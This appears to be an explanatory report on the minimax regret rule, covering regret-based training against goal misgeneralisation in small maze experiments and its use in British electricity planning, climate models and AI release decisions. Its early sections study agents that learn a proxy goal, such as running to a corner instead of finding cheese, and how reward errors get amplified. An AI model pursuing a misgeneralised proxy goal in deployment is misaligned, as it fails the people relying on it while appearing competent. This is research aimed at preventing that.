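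In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse when this can happen. A proxy goal, such as "reach the corner", rewards similar behaviour to the true goal in most training levels but very different behaviour in some new ones. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing, by a margin *C*, if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than *C* short of the best return under the true goal. Mazes with the cheese in the corner are non-distinguishing, and most others are distinguishing.

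Let *α* be the share of distinguishing levels in training and *β* the larger share that the agent meets in use, with returns on a scale from 0 to 1. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, so the analysis accepts any policy within *ε* of the best. Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, which maximises the expected return over a fixed mix of levels. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, there is a policy that

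- is within *ε* of the best expected return in training,
- pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use, and
- falls more than *βC* short of the best true return in use.

For example, suppose *α* and *ε* are both 0.01. A mouse that always runs to the corner can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing level. These levels make up 1% of training, so its average loss there is at most 0.01. If *β* is 0.9 and *C* is 0.8, it may lose more than 0.72 on average once deployed.

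Theorem 1 shows only that training can produce the wrong goal. The learning method determines which near-best policy the agent learns. The problem would disappear if training were perfect and every level had some chance of appearing, because the mouse can see the whole maze and could learn the best behaviour for each level.

Theorem 2 concerns minimax expected regret, the objective of minimising average regret on the worst distribution of training levels:

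$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ E_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\left[V^{*}(\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)\right]$$

Here *π* is the agent's policy, *θ* is a level, Λ is the adversary's distribution over levels, *V* is the policy's expected return and *V*\* is the highest possible expected return. When the agent is in use, any policy within *ε* of the minimum also has an expected return within *ε* of the best, whatever the share of distinguishing levels.

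The proof starts from the fact that the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is best in every level and has no regret anywhere. Minimax expected regret is therefore zero, and a policy within *ε* of it has an average regret of at most *ε* on every distribution the adversary could choose, including the distribution of levels the agent meets in use. If the adversary can find only a distribution within *η* of the worst, this limit rises to *ε* + *η*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within *ε* of the best on every distribution is within *ε* of minimax expected regret.

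The two theorems use different standards for the agent. With *ε* at 0.01, a mouse that fails completely in 1% of levels still meets the standard for ordinary training, but under minimax expected regret it cannot lose more than 0.01 in any level. Theorem 2 follows almost directly from this stricter standard, and it is harder to tell whether training can meet it.

### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small simulated worlds.

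| World | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

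They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. They compared ordinary training, which used domain randomisation, with two regret-based methods newer than PAIRED. Prioritised level replay draws levels at random, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the highest-regret levels for training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps. In the main experiments, these edits could vary a distinguishing level but couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

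Each method took the best possible return in a level to be either the highest return seen there during training or the true best return, which a separate algorithm calculated.

The regret-based methods mostly kept working at lower shares of distinguishing levels than ordinary training did. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them led the mouse to the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the true best return worked well in all three worlds at every share above zero, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The adversary found the rare levels and used them repeatedly. The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the estimated best return did worse than ordinary training.

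The failures were cases of goal misgeneralisation. The mice that missed the cheese in distinguishing levels still did well in non-distinguishing ones and were good at reaching the corner or the dish.

The regret-based methods needed about twice as much computing time in the two cheese worlds because they run extra trials to find suitable levels. Longer ordinary training made up only part of the difference in performance. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually overcame the problem after 200 million steps. At lower shares, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

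The thresholds of 1% and 10% may not apply elsewhere. In Cheese on a Dish, the experimenters made the dish more conspicuous by representing it six times in the mouse's input and the cheese only once. When each was represented once, every method was fairly robust, including ordinary training.

Maximin training did badly throughout. For most training shares in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels its adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents didn't become competent even in non-distinguishing levels.

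### What the levels and the reward leave out

Like any regret guarantee, Theorem 2 covers only the states in the model, which here are the levels the adversary can choose. When training contained no distinguishing levels, even the best method in the main experiments failed. ACCEL succeeded in a further experiment when its edits could move the cheese anywhere, but the experimenters had supplied the missing levels by allowing those edits.

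Partial coverage sometimes helps. In another experiment, the distinguishing levels in training had the cheese only in a region around the corner, while the test levels could have it anywhere. Some agents trained with regret-based methods still learned to find the cheese, but agents trained the ordinary way did not.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent learned to reach a yellow diamond and was then offered a red diamond and a yellow line. The experimenters had meant it to seek the shape, but it tended to go for the colour. As long as every diamond in training is yellow, the two goals lead to the same behaviour and have the same regret in every level. An adversary could not fix this, because an agent with the wrong goal could still have no regret.

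For an AI agent that uses websites and answers messages, a level would have to include whatever a person or another program might send it. Simulators and AI models that generate environments can greatly widen the range of levels, but developers will struggle to know whether they have included the situations that reveal a wrong goal. If every level available before release is non-distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as having the agent ask an expert for help.

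They also assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels, though they acknowledge that it may not be. An error there can do more damage under regret-based training than under ordinary training, because regret-based training amplifies rare signals whether they are right or wrong. Suppose a programming mistake rewards the mouse for reaching the dish instead of the cheese in one level out of a thousand. Under ordinary training, those levels make up 0.1% of the mouse's experience, and it may never learn to respond to them. Under regret-based training, a mouse that correctly goes to the cheese appears to have high regret in those levels, so the adversary picks them repeatedly until the mouse goes to the dish.

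Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that this kind of training will improve as AI does, because more capable systems should be better at finding or creating levels that expose a wrong goal. That is plausible if the reward is reliable, but a more capable adversary will also find more of the errors in an unreliable reward.

### When nobody knows the best return

The failure in Keys and Chests came from estimating the best return. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely earns a high return there by luck. If it could open three chests in a level but has always opened exactly one, its estimated regret is zero, and the adversary leaves out a level that it should choose. PAIRED could fail in a similar way, because if the antagonist also runs to the corner, the difference between the two agents' returns is zero wherever the cheese is.

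*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two common estimates of regret on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, ranging from levels the agent never solved to levels it always solved. One estimate measures how far the agent does better than it predicted, and the other compares its highest return so far with its predictions. Neither reliably identified the levels the agent could solve only sometimes. The second estimate rose slightly with the agent's success rate, although true regret falls as success rises. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

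True regret worked well when the experimenters could calculate it and used only solvable levels, so the problem was the estimates. They use learnability instead, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a level the agent solves with probability *p*. The table compares learnability with regret in a solvable level where success earns 1 and failure earns 0.

| Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
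| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Training on levels with high learnability produced more robust agents than existing regret-based methods in four test worlds. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also uses learnability to select levels. Selecting levels this way makes sense for teaching skills, because an agent gains little from levels it always or never solves.

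Learnability training looks less suitable for correcting a wrong goal. A mouse that always runs to the corner almost never finds cheese elsewhere, so levels with cheese elsewhere have nearly the highest possible regret and almost no learnability. Learnability training would mostly skip these levels unless the mouse sometimes found the cheese by chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied whether learnability protects against goal misgeneralisation, and Theorem 2 does not cover it.

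*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) returns to regret with a better estimate. Suppose that an agent starts in a position from which it wins 30% of the time, wanders into one from which it wins 80% of the time, and then loses. If the environment is deterministic and the agent's predictions are accurate, the regret is at least 0.5, because a better policy could have reached the second position deliberately. The paper averages estimates of this kind over the whole attempt.

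They tested the estimate in mazes where the agent sometimes has to find a key and unlock a door. Random generation rarely produces such mazes, and they are among the hardest to learn. Prioritised level replay did extremely poorly with the two older estimates and much better with the new one. Learnability also did poorly. A second method, which builds each maze as the agent explores it, did better still, especially in bigger mazes, but training took about four times as long.

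Agents that overrate their position can make an impossible level look promising, so Mead and colleagues give any level the agent has never solved a score of zero. This keeps out impossible levels, but it would also remove a maze where the mouse always runs to an empty corner, because failures alone don't show whether a level is impossible or the agent has the wrong goal.

### Regret that no training can remove

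Theorem 2 also assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong when the agent can't. In one of the paper's games, an agent pulls one of 64 levers. If the agent can see which lever is correct, it earns 1 for pulling that lever and −1 for pulling any other. If it can't, the rewards are 10 and −10.

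When the answer is hidden, the agent can do no better than guess at random, for an expected return of about −9.7. An agent that knew the answer would get a return of 10, so the regret is about 19.7, and training can't reduce it. The regret is at most 2 on levels where the answer is visible. The adversary therefore keeps picking levels with hidden answers, where the agent has nothing left to learn.

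In the experiment, an agent trained with prioritised level replay learned to guess as well as possible when the answer was hidden, but it failed when the answer was visible. It still satisfied minimax regret, because its maximum regret was as low as possible. Anderson and Zachary complained that one hopeless scenario can determine the choice under rules based on the worst-case cost, and the same happened here with regret.

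Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend Theorem 2 to agents that cannot see everything, but with a weaker guarantee. The shortfall it allows grows by the gap between the unavoidable regret on the adversary's worst distribution and the unavoidable regret on the levels the agent meets in use. If the answer is always visible in use, that gap is about 19.7. Returns in those levels range only from −1 to 1, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

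Beukman and colleagues propose repeating the process. First, they find a minimax regret policy and fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary picked. They then train again on the remaining levels, changing only the behaviour that isn't yet fixed, and so on. The maximum regret stays as low as before, and the worst regret in the remaining levels cannot rise. In the lever game, this method first fixes how the agent guesses, then teaches it to pull the correct lever when it can see the answer, which it did every time.

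Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to contain unavoidable regret, but they say it has seldom been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the rough regret estimates in use often miss it, so better estimates could make the problem more common. Their method also requires knowing which situations can arise in which levels, which may be impractical outside simple simulations.

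### Preparing more than one policy

Some regret is unavoidable only because a single policy has to serve several environments. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers a rescue team that prepares for several possible layouts of a disaster area. The team will learn the true layout just before it sets out but can train for only a few plans.

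They describe each layout as a Markov decision process. This is a model that gives the probability of each next situation, and the reward, for every action in every situation. An uncertain Markov decision process is a list of such models, one of which is true. The planner prepares *k* policies and, once the true model *M* is known, uses whichever has the least regret:

$$\min_{\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_k}\ \max_{M}\ \min_{i}\ \left[V^{*}(M) - V(M,\pi_i)\right]$$

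When *k* is 1, this is ordinary minimax regret over the models on the list. Lutz and colleagues prove that even this case is NP-hard. They turn a logic puzzle into a list of environments, one for each condition in the puzzle, so that a policy with no regret exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

Their algorithm still did well on moderate problems. Within five minutes, it found the best single policy and proved it optimal in 9 of 13 test cases, compared with 3 for the earlier exact method. Preparing a second policy removed all regret in two of the benchmarks and substantially reduced it in the others, while further policies helped less. If each policy needs separate safety testing or approval, a developer may therefore get most of the benefit from testing two.

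This works only if the true environment is on the list and the planner identifies it correctly.

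## How has the rule behaved in energy and climate planning?

Energy and climate planners write their own lists of scenarios. When they use minimax regret, the answer often depends on a few extreme scenarios. In Great Britain the rule is called "least worst regret", and it has helped determine how much generating capacity the government buys and which power lines the grid operator recommends.

### Buying enough capacity

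The government has to secure generating capacity years before anyone knows how cold the winter will be or how much electricity people will use. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) examines the calculation that National Grid, then the system operator, made in 2015 for the winter of 2019–20. National Grid valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000 and put the cost of new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt per year. An extra megawatt is therefore worth buying if there would otherwise be a shortage for more than 2.88 hours a year, which is close to the government's reliability standard of three hours.

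National Grid listed 19 scenarios, with five main ones and 14 variants. The capacity level with the smallest maximum regret was 47.8 gigawatts (GW). National Grid recommended 47.9 GW because it also wanted its figure to match one of the scenarios exactly.

Zachary proved that two scenarios always determine the minimax regret answer when the planner is choosing a single quantity and every scenario's cost curve is convex (bowl-shaped). The best level is usually where the largest regret from buying too little equals the largest regret from buying too much, as with releasing a system to a share of customers. In 2015 the two deciding scenarios were a low-demand variant and a cold-weather variant, neither among the five main scenarios, and National Grid would still have got 47.8 GW without the other 17.

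One advantage of this is that nobody needs to argue about the scenarios in the middle. National Grid left out the government's own scenario to keep its advice independent, and the least worst regret answer stayed the same. Leaving it out would have moved an equally weighted analysis of the main scenarios from 47.7 to 48.0 GW. But the two extreme scenarios need a lot of care, and Zachary points out that they are often relatively minor ones.

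### Adding or dropping one scenario

Suppose that each extra gigawatt halves the expected amount of unmet demand. If *L* is the best capacity for the lowest scenario and *H* is the best for the highest, Zachary's formula for the least worst regret capacity becomes

$$L + \log_2\!\left(\frac{2^{H-L}-1}{(H-L)\ln 2}\right)$$

The scenarios in this table are invented, and the numbers in the first column are the best capacity for each one.

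| Scenarios listed (GW) | Least worst regret | Lowest expected cost with equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 46, 47, 48, 49, 50 | 48.4 | 48.6 |
| 46, 50 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| 46, 47, 48, 49 | 47.8 | 47.9 |
| 46, 47, 48, 49, 50, 52 | 49.9 | 50.0 |

Adding the 52 GW scenario raises the least worst regret capacity by 1.5 GW, which would cost about £73 million a year at National Grid's price. Minimising expected cost with equal probabilities is almost as sensitive. But a planner who uses probabilities can give the new scenario a 1% chance, which raises the recommended capacity only from 48.6 to 48.8 GW.

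Leaving the scenario out can be far more expensive. With the original five scenarios, the planner buys 48.4 GW and calculates a maximum regret of about £62 million a year. If the country turns out to need 52 GW, the regret is about £590 million. Including the scenario would have limited the regret to about £126 million.

The real 2015 answer was less fragile than the one in this example. Giving all 19 scenarios equal probability would have led to 48.0 GW, only 0.2 GW more than the least worst regret answer, partly because the scenarios were fairly evenly spaced.

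### The operator's safeguards and its critics

The operator also used least worst regret for the transmission network. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which now does this job, describes applying the rule when a project's best delivery date is the earliest possible one in at least one scenario, so waiting could make the project late.

NESO describes two safeguards against spurious recommendations. A committee reviews unclear cases, with the energy regulator invited to observe. Analysts also calculate how probable each scenario would have to be to justify the recommendation. For the 2015 capacity decision, Zachary found that one such set of probabilities was 68% for the low-demand variant, 32% for the cold variant and zero for every other scenario. Anyone who finds the implied probabilities absurd has a reason to question the result, although many other sets would also have justified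 47.8 GW.

NESO's *Advanced Modelling for Network Planning Under Uncertainty* proposed a further response, which was to multiply each scenario's regret by a weight before finding the maximum. After a trial, NESO kept this method from 2021/22 to help its committee discuss marginal projects. In the invented example, halving the weight on the 52 GW scenario lowers the choice from 49.9 to 49.5 GW. Below a weight of about one tenth, the scenario has no effect and the choice returns to 48.4 GW.

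In *CSNP*, a note on NESO's planned Centralised Strategic Network Plan, Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) object to this abrupt disappearance and can find no theory of probability that supports the weights. They call the objectivity of the unweighted rule "illusory", because somebody still has to decide which scenarios to include. They also warn that interested parties could manipulate the result by adding options, because the option the rule selects can depend on which others are available.

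In the main report on the same project, Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, described least worst regret as the tool then in use for network investment and recommended replacing it with robust Bayesian analysis. The planner would assign probabilities to the scenarios, vary those probabilities within plausible limits, and look for a decision that stays close to the best across that range. Least worst regret came second of the four methods they scored. Dent, Wilson and Zachary also co-authored this report, so it does not independently support Zachary's earlier criticism.

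NESO had its own practical reason to reconsider the rule. It says it is moving to a single pathway for the nearer term, which leaves the rule without several scenarios to compare, and that it needs to build some lines ahead of demand. On its project page, *CSNP Decision Making Tool*, NESO says it has "historically used" least worst regret.

### A premium on top of the rule

Least worst regret was still part of the capacity calculation in 2025 and 2026, but NESO no longer relied on it alone. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025), which scrutinises the calculation for the government, supported NESO's recommendation to buy 5.8 GW in the auction held a year before the winter of 2026/27, including 0.4 GW on top of the least worst regret result. In the *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2026), the panel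 again accepted an additional 0.4 GW, this time within a recommendation of 5.0 GW for the following winter.

The panel attributes the premium to changes in the list of scenarios. NESO now simulates more of the uncertainty, including some of the risk that promised capacity never arrives, and compares fewer separate scenarios under least worst regret. The result alone would have given less reliability than earlier recommendations, so NESO added enough capacity to restore the previous level. The shorter list produced a less cautious answer, although NESO also changed other parts of the method.

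The correction was larger than the 0.2 GW gap between least worst regret and equal probabilities in 2015. It also shows that the government's tolerance of risk partly determines the result. Ministers have in practice accepted more reliability than the official three-hour standard requires, and the values for unmet demand and new capacity are more than ten years old. The panel wants the government to review the standard and use a more formal method for setting any premium.

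The panel notes that a blackout would do some damage to NESO's reputation, but that NESO pays none of the cost of buying too much capacity. The panel has no evidence that NESO has substantially exploited its position, but an operator with these incentives might well find it easier to include a cold, high-demand scenario than to leave it out.

### A thousand scenarios in one model

Computers make it possible to use a much longer list of scenarios. In *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future*, Wiest, Nolzen and colleagues (2025) studied how Switzerland should use its limited supply of wood residues, manure and other biomass in a net-zero energy system in 2050. They sampled 1,000 scenarios with different demands, discount rates, technology costs, and resource prices and availability. They grouped the best plans into five strategies and added two for comparison: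 one that continues the present use of biomass, mostly for low-temperature heat, and one that uses no biomass.

| Strategy | Average regret | Regret exceeded in 10% of scenarios | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuels and chemicals | 39 | 115 | 562 |
| Biomethane | 55 | 96 | 677 |
| Biofuel | 59 | 150 | 702 |
| Chemicals | 65 | 197 | 816 |
| Hydrogen | 186 | 351 | 593 |
| Present use | 3,206 | 4,215 | 5,310 |
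| No biomass | 5,268 | 6,532 | 7,963 |

The figures are in millions of Swiss francs a year. Making fuels and chemicals has both the lowest average and the lowest maximum regret. Hydrogen is a close second on maximum regret, but its average regret is by far the highest of the five new strategies. It does badly when there is little permanent storage for carbon dioxide, because turning biomass into hydrogen releases the carbon.

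The gap of 31 million between the two lowest maximums is weak evidence, because a different thousand scenarios could reverse the order.

The case against the present use of biomass is much stronger. Its regret was at least 1,454 million in every scenario, while the regret of the five new strategies never exceeded 816 million. All five therefore beat it by at least 638 million in all 1,000 scenarios, so a planner could reject it without using minimax regret. Removing anything from the list would not change that.

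But all the scenarios use the same model of the Swiss energy system, so they share any mistakes in it. The model excludes imported biomass and crops grown for energy.

### A hundred climate models

Climate economists use integrated assessment models, which combine a simple climate model with a model of the economy, to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided. In an early study, Iverson (2012) applied minimax regret to one of these, William Nordhaus's DICE model. The study used three levels of climate sensitivity and three levels of economic damage, according to Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. All nine combinations shared the same underlying structure, which can also be wrong. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reports that researchers found the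 climate part of the 2016 version of DICE miscalibrated when they checked it against detailed climate models.

Rennels and colleagues varied the structure of the model. They combined five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions and five models of climate damage, which gave 100 combined models. For each one, they found the emissions path with the highest expected welfare. They then tried every path in every model and measured its regret against the path found for that model.

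The minimax regret path reaches zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 and goes below zero soon afterwards. About 80% of the candidate paths reach zero later, and 30% reach it only after 2100. The path with the lowest mean regret also reaches zero in 2050, but goes below zero several decades later than the minimax regret path. Rennels and colleagues also calculated a path that maximises average welfare across all the models, treating each as equally likely. That path reaches zero nearly 30 years after the two regret paths.

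Here least worst regret favours very rapid investment, although Palmer and colleagues thought the rule too risk-averse for ambitious investment in the electricity network. It does so because cutting emissions too slowly can cause far more regret than cutting them too fast. Average regret was about four times as high for paths that emitted about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount as for paths that emitted 500 billion tonnes less. Maximum regret was about 15 times as high.

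Rennels and colleagues attribute the faster cuts to the shift from maximising expected welfare to avoiding regret, but this shift cannot fully explain them. When both rules choose from the same list of paths, the path with the lowest mean regret is also the one with the highest mean welfare. The path that took nearly 30 years longer was not among the 100 candidates, and this difference in the available options can also affect the result.

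| Year of zero emissions | Regret if damage is mild | Regret if damage is severe | Mean regret | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| 2080 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2110 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

If the list contains only the paths that are best for one model or the other, 2050 and 2110, both rules choose 2050. If it also contains the compromise, 2080, both choose that. A minimax search over all feasible paths might still have favoured 2050 in the real study, but the published comparison cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the list.

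### How much depends on the most damaging models?

In the damage model that Burke and colleagues published in 2015, warming reduces economic growth, so the losses persist and accumulate. In the other four damage models, warming reduces output only in the year concerned. The growth model appears in 20 of the 100 combinations, and those 20 dominate the highest regrets.

Rennels and colleagues had to adjust the growth model before running it to 2300, because without limits some cold countries would have gained thousands of times their national income from warming. They capped gains at 500% of a country's income and losses at 100%, whereas earlier work had capped gains at 100%. The regrets that matter most for the choice therefore depend partly on a cap the modellers had to pick.

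Rennels and colleagues did not repeat the selection without those 20 combinations, so it is unclear whether the 2050 date would stay the same. The similar result for mean regret does not settle this, because very large regrets also raise an average. When they used a higher discount rate, which gives less weight to the distant future, most paths became less strict, but the main finding held.

The list covers damage more thoroughly than the cost of preventing it. Both cost models come from the 2016 version of DICE and differ in when they allow the world to remove more carbon dioxide than it emits. Adding a model in which rapid cuts were politically or technically much harder could increase the regret from acting fast. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge this gap and also suggest adding climate tipping points, which could instead favour faster cuts. Cai describes a study in which five interacting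 tipping risks raised the initial estimate of the harm from an extra tonne of carbon nearly eightfold.

### Checking the rule against what happened

These studies compare the rule's choices with modelled futures, and none tests a choice against later events. Zachary's paper appeared three years before the winter it concerned. The Swiss strategies are for 2050, and the climate paths run to 2300. Even in 2050, nobody will be able to observe the regret directly, because that requires knowing what would have happened under a different choice.

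Feedback comes sooner for electricity capacity, because each year NESO compares its winter forecasts with what happened. But a winter without power cuts does not show that the government bought the right amount, since buying far too much would also have prevented them. The amount bought also depends on more than the rule's answer. In 2025, NESO recommended 40.1 GW for 2029/30. DESNZ (2026) then set an auction target of 39.4 GW and held back another 1.0 GW for a later auction.

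A more useful test would compare the old lists of scenarios with what happened. After each winter, NESO could check whether demand and available supply had fallen between the two extremes that determined its recommendation. It could also use the actual figures to estimate the regret of the capacity that least worst regret chose and the capacity that equal probabilities would have given. The annual capacity reports go back to 2014, probably long enough to show whether the lists have been consistently too narrow, but too short to show how well they cover a once-in-a-century winter.

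## When does the rule restrict an AI system too much or release it too soon?

A developer with a new AI system may have no record to check its scenarios against, whereas electricity planners can compare their old scenarios with a few winters. A developer using minimax regret will restrict the system too much if it lists a terrible outcome that is very unlikely. It will release the system too soon if it leaves out a terrible outcome that is fairly likely, exaggerates the benefits of release, or wrongly believes that a small release can do only a little harm.

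### A catastrophe on the list

The developer in the release example stages the release when its list has only a sound state and a flawed state. Suppose it now adds the catastrophe it had overlooked, in which somebody uses the system to cause a disaster.

| Option | Payoff if sound | Payoff if flawed | Payoff in the catastrophe | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −60 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
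| Stage | 70 | −10 | −200 | 200 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The rule now selects withholding, whether the chance of the catastrophe is one in two or one in a billion. It does so because staging loses more than 100 in the catastrophe, while the developer's regret from withholding is at most 100.

If the chance of the catastrophe is *q* and the sound and flawed states share the remaining probability equally, staging has an expected payoff of 30 − 230*q*, which is positive when *q* is below about 13%. Releasing has a lower expected payoff than staging at every *q*. If the true chance is 1%, the developer gives up an average of 27.7 by withholding. If it is 20%, staging would lose 16 on average, so withholding is better.

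Weighted regret scales down the regret under hypotheses that fit the evidence badly, so the developer can return to staging. If the sound and flawed states keep a weight of 1, the developer stages once the weight on the catastrophic state falls below 0.5. A single test result would be enough if it were less than half as likely in the catastrophic state as in the other two. A developer that started with a probability of one third for each state and maximised expected utility would need stronger evidence, with a result less than 0.3 times as likely in the catastrophic state as in the other two.

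The developer could also decide in advance how to act on a test result. Suppose a test catches 99 in 100 catastrophic systems and passes 99 in 100 of the others. Staging the release if the system passes, and withholding it otherwise, has a maximum regret of 30.7, far below the 100 for withholding whatever the result. But if the system passes and the developer then recalculates, the catastrophe is still possible, staging still has a maximum regret of 200, and the rule selects withholding. Like the investor who planned to sell a falling stock, the developer abandons its plan. For the test to affect its decision, the developer has to commit to the plan beforehand or use weights.

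### A disaster that only the system can prevent

Withholding may not be safe either. Suppose the developer adds a fourth state, an attack that the system could help to stop. In that state, the payoffs are 50 for releasing, 40 for staging and −300 for withholding.

| States listed | Maximum regret of releasing | Of staging | Of withholding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, flawed | 60 | 30 | 100 | Stage |
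| Sound, flawed, catastrophe | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | Withhold |
| Sound, flawed, catastrophe, attack | 1,000 | 200 | 350 | Stage |

The rule again selects staging, regardless of the new state's probability. Under expected utility, giving the attack a 1% chance would hardly matter, because the developer should then withhold the system when the chance of catastrophe reaches about 14% instead of about 13%.

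This makes the rule easy to manipulate. If someone who wants the system restricted describes a worse catastrophe, in which staging loses 400, the rule selects withholding again. Someone who wants it released can respond by describing a worse attack. Each has to show only that their scenario belongs on the list, not that it is likely.

### When each error occurs

With two options and two states, it is possible to say exactly when the rule goes wrong. Suppose that releasing a system gains *G* if it is safe and loses *H* if it is dangerous, while withholding it yields 0. The maximum regret is *H* for releasing and *G* for withholding, so the rule selects releasing when *G* is larger than *H*. If *p* is the true chance that the system is safe, releasing is better on average when

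$$p > \frac{H}{G+H}$$

Minimax regret and expected value agree when *p*, the chance that the system is safe, is one half. Minimax regret restricts too much when the loss *H* from releasing an unsafe system is larger than the gain *G* from releasing a safe one, but *p* is above *H*/(*G* + *H*). It releases too soon when *G* is larger than *H* but *p* is below that fraction. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 1,000, the rule withholds a system even if *p* is well above 91%. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 60, it releases a system even if *p* is well below 37.5%.

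Errors in the model can lead a developer to restrict a system too much or release it too soon. Even if the developer lists the right states and options, it can be too cautious because it exaggerates the harm or overlooks what people lose when it withholds the system.

The rule can also lead to release too soon when harm is wrongly modelled as unavoidable. If a rival is certain to release an equivalent system in the model, the catastrophe might bring a loss of 1,000 whatever the developer does. Every option then has zero regret in that state, and the rule selects staging again. But if the rival would in fact have held back, staging causes a disaster that withholding would have prevented. Two developers that each expect the other to release could both release systems that neither would have released alone.

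### Releasing to only some users

When the developer can only release or withhold, and considers just the sound and flawed states, the minimax-regret choice is to release to 62.5% of users. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives a general argument for dividing people between two policies. He imagines a fatal disease, x-pox, with two possible treatments. One works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either the whole population or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the population is certain to save half.

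Manski thinks people can reasonably argue for either choice. The case for dividing the population is stronger if the disease comes in two waves, because the first wave shows which treatment works and doctors can then save everyone in the second.

His formula for a new policy is a more general version of the one for a sliding-scale release. If the existing policy is known to yield *W*, and the new one could yield anything from *L* to *U*, minimax regret gives the new policy to the share

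$$\frac{U-W}{U-L}$$

The two are the same when *W* is 0. *Diversified Treatment Under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2009) shows that minimax regret leads to this kind of division in a large class of planning problems.

The planner can recalculate the share as evidence arrives. In Manski's example, a school district adds a summer programme before high school. At first it knows only that pupils in the programme will complete an average of between 0 and 4 grades, compared with 2.7 without it, so it enrols 32.5% of pupils. As results narrow the range over four years, the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and then 100%. An AI developer could similarly expand the release from 62.5% to 83% of users if early use showed that a flaw could cause a loss of at most 20 instead of 60.

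This assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. If any release causes the full harm, perhaps because the first users can copy the system, releasing to 62.5% of users still has a regret of 37.5 if the system is sound, but 60 if it is flawed. Releasing to everyone also has a maximum regret of 60 and does better if the system is sound. Limiting the number of users would therefore reduce the benefits without reducing the harm. Manski recognises this problem in climate policy, where governments could set different emissions rules for different firms but could not confine the warming to the firms that caused it.

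The mistake is much more serious if the possible harm is 1,000. Manski's formula then gives a share of 9.1%, with a maximum regret of 91, but if any release causes the full harm, that cautious-looking choice has a regret of 1,000.

In an intermediate case, suppose that ten of a million potential users would use the system to cause the catastrophe, and that any one of them could do it alone. A random 9.1% of users would include at least one of the ten about 61% of the time, which gives an expected regret of about 614. The best share of users to release to falls to about 1%, and its maximum regret of 99 is barely lower than the 100 for withholding the system. Choosing the users carefully would help much more than reducing their number, because a developer that could identify the ten could release the system to everybody else.

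Manski also considers the objection that dividing people at random treats equals unequally. He replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment, and that societies already accept random selection for jury service and tax audits. This reply is weaker for an AI release, because much of the harm may fall on people who never use the system.

### Should regulators plan for the worst?

Regulators have argued for decades about how much to base decisions on the worst case, though mostly about maximin rather than minimax regret. Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) considers cases in which a regulator can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. The term "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished this kind of uncertainty from measurable risk in 1921.

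The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of maximin. He thought it made sense when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these three conditions and added that the threats must be realistic.

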